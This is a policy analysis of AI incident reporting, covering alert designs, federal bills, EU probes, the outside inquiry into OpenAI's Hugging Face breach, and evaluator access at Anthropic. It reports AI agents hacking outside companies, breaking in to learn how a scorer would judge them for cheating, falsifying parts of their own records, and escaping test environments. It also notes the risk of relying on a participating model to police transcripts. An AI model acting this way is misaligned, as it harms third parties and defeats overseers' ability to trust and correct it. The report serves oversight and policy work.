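Wei and Heim list seven basic choices in designing a reporting system, including what happens after a report arrives. Lawmakers in California and New York gave this choice little attention, probably because they mainly wanted to inform themselves, which is a reasonable aim for a first law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and lists how to triage incident information among the choices the state still has to make.

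### Three ways to send lessons back

The simplest remedy is a rapid alert. The authority would read each report within a day and send every frontier developer a few sentences on which activity was affected and what to check, without naming the company involved. The company could object to particular details but not block the alert. For the hypothetical intrusion, the alert might read: "A supposedly sealed test network from an outside contractor had internet access. Check yours today."

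Recipients might guess who had reported the incident, but they could act on the alert without knowing. An alert from a government is also safer under antitrust law than a conversation between competitors, because the companies don't exchange anything. Cal OES may already be allowed to send such alerts, since SB 53 limits who can receive the reports themselves and doesn't mention warnings based on them. An amendment would remove the doubt. The office would also need staff who can recognise which reports matter to other developers, and it would have to send alerts to suppliers and to companies outside California.

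In a second design, a developer would file one report that goes simultaneously to the authority and to a body such as the Frontier Model Forum. This would be faster than waiting for officials to write an alert, and the Forum's staff are better placed to judge the technical details. But developers would write knowing that a regulator would read their reports, so the Forum might receive cautious legal language instead of an engineer's best guess about what went wrong.

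The third is a federal hub. The non-profit The Future Society has proposed a national database in which companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and could choose to report near misses. Its director of US AI governance, Caroline Jeanmarie, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that investigators who saw several similar incidents could look for a common cause. With such a hub, investigators might have noticed in summer 2026 that three developers' incidents involved the same contractor.

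State law already allows for a hub. California can let a developer satisfy SB 53 by following an equivalent federal rule, and New York's new office will be able to approve federal standards for the same purpose, according to Davis Polk. A developer could then file one report instead of three. But the federal rule need not require any report to California, so the state could lose direct access to incident reports.

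Congress has already required the government to share lessons from reports of cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to immediately review reports of continuing threats for technical traces that it can anonymise and share, and to publish quarterly summaries. The Act also limits the use of a report in lawsuits and enforcement. An AI law could copy these provisions almost word for word.

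Four years after that act passed, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework. The institute expects defining "critical safety incident" to cause similar trouble.

### What the federal bills would add

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

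| Proposal | Distinctive feature | What it could mean for incident sharing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The new regulator could become a hub, but developers would have less to gain from reporting to it if it set no standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | A developer seeking approval may be more open about past incidents, or more afraid to mention them |
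| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators could notice the same fault at two developers, but liability would make written reports riskier |

The last column is a judgement about likely effects, not a list of provisions. Any of these regulators would know more about incidents than any single developer. Whichever bill advances, a sentence requiring the regulator to send anonymised warnings to other developers would add little burden and do more for incident sharing than a longer list of things to report.

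### Whether duties to report discourage sharing

The Frontier Model Forum argues that overly broad reporting duties could discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. An engineer who would readily tell a counterpart at another company about an odd test result may say nothing if doing so could trigger a 48-hour reporting deadline and a government inquiry. The Forum adds that too many minor reports would make the serious ones harder to find. Both arguments are sensible, but the Forum's brief gives no example of a sector where mandatory reporting reduced voluntary sharing.

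Critics of voluntary systems answer that companies will leave out whatever they most want to hide. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told Bloomberg Government that when firms conceal a security breach, only the attackers know about it. Developers' public documents give this view some support. The Future of Life Institute reviewed them in late 2025 and found no serious-incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though the companies may have had internal ones.

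Other sectors run both systems at once, and their experience doesn't fully support either side. In 2001, Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, but also made the reports confidential and promised not to punish people for what they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. A duty to report can therefore increase candour if it comes with protection. The Danish figures don't show how much of the rise came from the duty and how much from the protection, but the protection probably mattered more.

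Before the 2025 collision in Washington, pilots' voluntary reports recorded close calls most often, followed by controllers' mandatory reports and then controllers' voluntary ones. Nuclear plants in the United States must also notify their regulator of certain events, often within hours, and the regulator publishes most of these notices. The operators still share further details through their own institute, INPO.

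A duty to report doesn't help when people fail to recognise that an event is reportable. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that 12% of harmful events among Medicare hospital patients met a state's rules for mandatory reporting, but that hospitals had reported only 1%. The main reason seemed to be that staff had not recognised the events as reportable, rather than that hospitals were hiding them. Similarly, a stricter law would not have helped much in summer 2026, because most of the delay came before anyone had recognised the incidents.

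The Forum's warning about broad reporting duties also does little to explain why there is no public sign that developers used their voluntary channel that summer. The United States had no broad duties that could have discouraged them. SB 53 was the only US law of its kind in force, and its definition of an incident was so narrow that an ordinary warning between engineers would hardly ever have triggered a duty to report.

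Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, raised a different objection, telling Bloomberg Government that reports could lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie replied that a company which took part in industry-wide monitoring and acted on the lessons would have documents to show that it had been careful. Her reply does not hold for a company that ignored a warning.

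A sensible compromise is to require developers to report a short list of serious events, including intrusions into outside systems, and to protect voluntary warnings about everything else. The event itself should trigger the duty to report, whether or not the developer has told anyone about it. SB 53 already works this way, since the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Keeping quiet among its peers then gives a company no legal advantage, though it does make the authorities less likely to find out. Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by penalizing concealment much more heavily than late reporting.

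### What followed disclosure in Europe

The European Commission's response to the incidents of summer 2026 is the best available test of what happens to a developer that discloses an incident. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that, according to an official on 31 July, both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. Two days later the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI rules. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can now demand evaluations of a model, restrict its sale and fine a company just for refusing to answer questions.

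In August the Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies around the world, as Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported. By mid-October it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their incidents, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated as the first test of how far the Act reaches. The AI Office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story.

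The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies, and how each developer had since changed its risk assessments. KultureGeek reports that the Commission received the answers on 24 November.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

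This could discourage other developers from disclosing their failures. The two companies that published the most about theirs are the first to face investigation, while the reports of planned proceedings don't mention Meta, which published only a brief statement. California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents.

But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems and Anthropic's got into the systems of three organisations, while Meta confirmed only one intrusion. A regulator therefore had good reason to start with OpenAI and Anthropic, however much they had published. OpenAI probably couldn't have hidden its role for long, so staying silent might only have delayed the investigation and added concealment to the complaint.

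The size of the possible fine makes this choice important. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum is $600 million. If disclosing an incident brings a 10% chance of that fine, the expected cost is $60 million, ten times what developer A gained from warning its rival in the earlier worked example. If the company stays silent and there is a 40% chance that the incident comes out anyway, the expected cost is the same when a quarter of incidents discovered that way lead to the full fine. If the share is higher, disclosure is cheaper. These probabilities are invented, but the Commission can influence the real ones by saying how much credit it will give for a prompt and complete report.

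Besides deciding on a fine, the Commission could help other developers learn from the incidents. The replies it received in November should describe what OpenAI and Anthropic changed after their models escaped, which is what a competitor running similar tests would most want to know. The Commission could publish the common lessons without naming either company or waiting for its investigations to end, but the AI Act doesn't require it to.

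## Investigating incidents and checking that lessons are applied

A developer that reports an incident to a government or to competitors usually gives its own explanation of what went wrong. That explanation can be wrong, as Anthropic's first one partly was in July 2026. Outside investigators can check it against the records and have less reason to favour a version that makes the company look good.

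### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face breach while its own investigation was still under way. They took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

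The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI added the one about whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

The investigators could read the records only in OpenAI's offices, initially for two days. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth and could ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators could still describe these terms and say whether the missing material mattered. Their private report quoted the models' written reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

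OpenAI invited them back twice, and the return visits proved essential. After the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, each recording the work of one agent (a single running copy of a model). To find out how much they were missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

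OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. They also learned that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, all as small experiments. There is no sign that OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts to mislead anyone, but a two-day inquiry would have missed this. Future investigators should run the same test before they trust the records a company gives them.

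The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and often accepted the attackers' justifications. The investigators noticed no lies, but doubted they would have caught any. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks he probably will have one in future. Investigators could reduce that risk by checking the work with another company's open-weight model, which could run on the developer's own computers so that the records stay inside the company.

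### What the inquiry found and what it left out

The investigators published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI and four weeks after they agreed on the questions. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

They also corrected press accounts of the motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. The press had usually described them as looking for the benchmark's answers, but the agents had worked out within hours how to generate those.

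This matters to other developers because hiding the answers would not have removed the motive. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way, and ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs pose such tasks. Developers running the benchmark can remove tasks they know are impossible, or stop agents that have made no progress.

OpenAI's own report covered a longer period in less depth. Mowshowitz complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI had reflected little on its decisions and safety culture. Forlini pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

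The outside inquiry couldn't fill most of these gaps. It mainly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the inquiry covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts", according to a New York Times story in The Indian Express, *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

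The agreed questions also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. Outsiders therefore studied the models, while OpenAI and advisers it hired, including the security firm CrowdStrike, examined the company's response. No independent party reported on why staff let the June run continue.

The list also did not include the origin of the behaviour in training. METR had proposed in July that investigators be able to search training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough inquiry, it suggested removing parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changed, The Decoder reported. Developers with similar training methods would have learned most from that work, but it would also have exposed the most trade secrets.

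Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but any investigator who needs an invitation will have this worry.

### The review of Anthropic's incidents

METR's planned review of Anthropic's hacking incidents had apparently not appeared by early November 2026. METR's publication list then included reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, but nothing on the incidents. METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's research is moving was a separate project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted.

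The review has already had one useful effect, because preparing for it led Anthropic to find its fourth incident.

### Two public models

The United States has tried two kinds of public investigator that could serve as models for AI. The NTSB investigates transport accidents, and the Cyber Safety Review Board studied major computer security incidents from 2022 until January 2025.

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
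|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts an investigation | The board, and the law requires it for some accidents | The board or the government | The company |
| How investigators get evidence | Inspections and subpoenas | Voluntary cooperation | Data the company agrees to share |
| Who controls the report | The board | The board and the government | The investigators, after the company's redactions |
| Who must answer the recommendations | The transport secretary, within 90 days | Nobody | Nobody, and proposed fixes were out of scope |

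Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department. Its independence has limits, since President Trump dismissed one of its members in 2025. The NTSB doesn't decide who is legally liable, and plaintiffs suing for damages can use the facts its investigators collect but not its conclusions about an accident's cause. Companies therefore have less reason to fight over those conclusions.

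A company involved in an accident can send engineers, but not lawyers or insurers, to help establish the facts. The board writes the analysis alone. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog could all have taken part under these rules. OpenAI's competitors could have waited for the recommendations and would not have seen its secrets.

The board can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it keeps a public record of each one and of whether it considers the response acceptable, so the public can see when a warning is ignored. The FAA still failed to act on some recommendations before the 2025 Washington collision.

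To handle an AI case, the NTSB would need legal authority beyond transport, staff who understand how companies train frontier models, and secure computers for the records. It would also need a government body that was required to respond to its recommendations, which the US doesn't yet have for AI. Its investigations are also slow, often taking one to two years, but it can issue urgent recommendations earlier, as it did about six weeks after the Washington collision. An AI investigator could issue urgent recommendations within days.

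The Cyber Safety Review Board was easier to set up and remove. President Biden created it by executive order, with members from government and industry who kept their other jobs. The order required it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies broke into the networks of several federal agencies, but it reviewed the Log4j flaw instead. A board for AI should have a fixed list of events that it must investigate, so that it can't avoid an awkward one.

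The board's last report, in 2024, shows what outsiders can add. Hackers linked to China had used a Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. Microsoft published a likely explanation of how they got the key, and later told the board that it was inaccurate. It corrected the public version only months afterwards, after the board repeatedly asked about it. A company that relied on the first explanation might have fixed the wrong problem.

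Microsoft cooperated, but the board could not have compelled it to. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of US telephone companies. Democratic senators later asked the department to re-establish the board.

An AI version would need a basis in law, the power to demand records, and permanent staff. It would also struggle to find members without a conflict of interest, since many experts on frontier models work for frontier developers. The old board's deputy chair was a Google executive, and someone else had to fill that role for the Microsoft review.

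### Evaluators with employee-like access

Both boards start work after something has gone wrong. Evaluators already working inside a developer could begin immediately, and might notice near misses that nobody would report to a public board. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access much like an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing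 the redacted material.

These terms are much better than those of the study of research speed, in which METR could list some important evidence in a table but not discuss it.

No other evaluator had this level of access when Anthropic announced the arrangement. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews for Anthropic and needs permission to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised an arrangement similar to METR's. It also lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories of the White House accord. The accord commits them to working with outside auditors or evaluators, but an occasional audit might satisfy this commitment.

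Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues, so an engineer can mention an odd result without filing a formal report. This is a clear strength of the arrangement as a standing source of incident reports. But access alone doesn't ensure that anyone notices an incident. Anthropic's own staff had at least as much access as METR's team, and they didn't find the January intrusion until August.

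The published terms also don't mention warning other developers. If METR finds an open test network, a report months later will be too late for a competitor using the same network. Anthropic could agree in advance to let METR send other developers a short notice within a day, and leave arguments about redactions for the full report.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to hold no shares in the company, and METR doesn't take payment for such assessments, but it still depends on Anthropic for access.

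Anthropic argues that publishing some evidence would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators should see it and publish their reasoned conclusions instead. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra replies in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might escape human control, so it is too early to rely on auditors' verdicts. Cotra's argument is stronger for incident sharing, because an engineer at another company can use a description of the fault and a test for it, but can do little with a verdict that the incident was handled well.

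### How to judge a sharing system

A sharing system works if developers fix problems because of warnings they received. Five measures would help to show whether that happens:

| Measure | Example from 2026 | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to first warning | Anthropic told Irregular and the victims three days after identifying its first incidents | It looks short if a company is slow to recognise incidents |
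| Share of recipients that searched their own records | Anthropic began searching two days after OpenAI's disclosure | A careless search counts as much as a thorough one |
| Time to fix | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after finding the July compromise | The fix may not work, and OpenAI's models were back on the internet a day later |
| Repeat incidents with a known cause | Anthropic found more leaks of reasoning to its scoring systems after it thought almost all were gone | The numbers are small, so luck matters |
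| Near misses reported for each harmful event | No published figure | It rises if companies hide harmful events |

The first measure needs to be counted both from the first alert and from the moment when somebody understood it. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took 24 days from the first alert but one day from when somebody understood it. Publishing only the shorter figure would reward companies for not looking into alerts.

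Recipients should also report searches that find nothing, because otherwise nobody can tell whether they searched. For example, METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

A developer can test how thoroughly it searches its logs for incidents by hiding some invented ones in them. Suppose it hides 20 and the search finds 16. The search probably misses about a fifth of similar cases, so if it also finds four real incidents, the best estimate of the true number is five. The invented cases have to resemble real ones, because if they are easier to find, the estimate will be too low.

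Of these measures, the number of repeat incidents most directly reflects the purpose of a sharing system, but a single year's figure is weak evidence. Suppose a group of developers averages four repeats a year and then has two. If incidents happen independently and nothing has improved, a year with two or fewer repeats would occur about 24% of the time.

### Why more reports can be good or bad news

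A count of AI incident reports would be as hard to interpret as aviation's. Suppose developers report all of their harmful events but only some of their near misses. In the first year they send 30 reports, and in the second year they send 60. Either of these second years would produce that total:

| | First year | Second year, safer | Second year, more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses that happened | 200 | 180 | 400 |
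| Share of near misses reported | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Near misses reported | 20 | 54 | 40 |
| Harmful events, all reported | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| Total reports | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Near misses reported per harmful event | 2 | 9 | 2 |

In the safer year, staff trusted the system more and reported more of what they saw. In the more dangerous year, incidents of every kind happened twice as often. The last row distinguishes the two cases, but only because developers reported every harmful event. If they had hidden five of the first year's ten harmful events, the ratio would have risen from 2 to 4 without any improvement in safety.

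Somebody therefore has to estimate how much goes unreported, and evaluators with access to a developer's logs could do it. They could pick records at random until they had found 20 near misses, then check how many of those the staff had reported. If staff had reported 6, the reporting rate would be about 30%, and 54 reports would suggest about 180 near misses. With a sample that small, though, the true number could plausibly be from about 100 to 450. So the evaluators would need to find a few hundred near misses to tell a safer year from a slightly more dangerous one.
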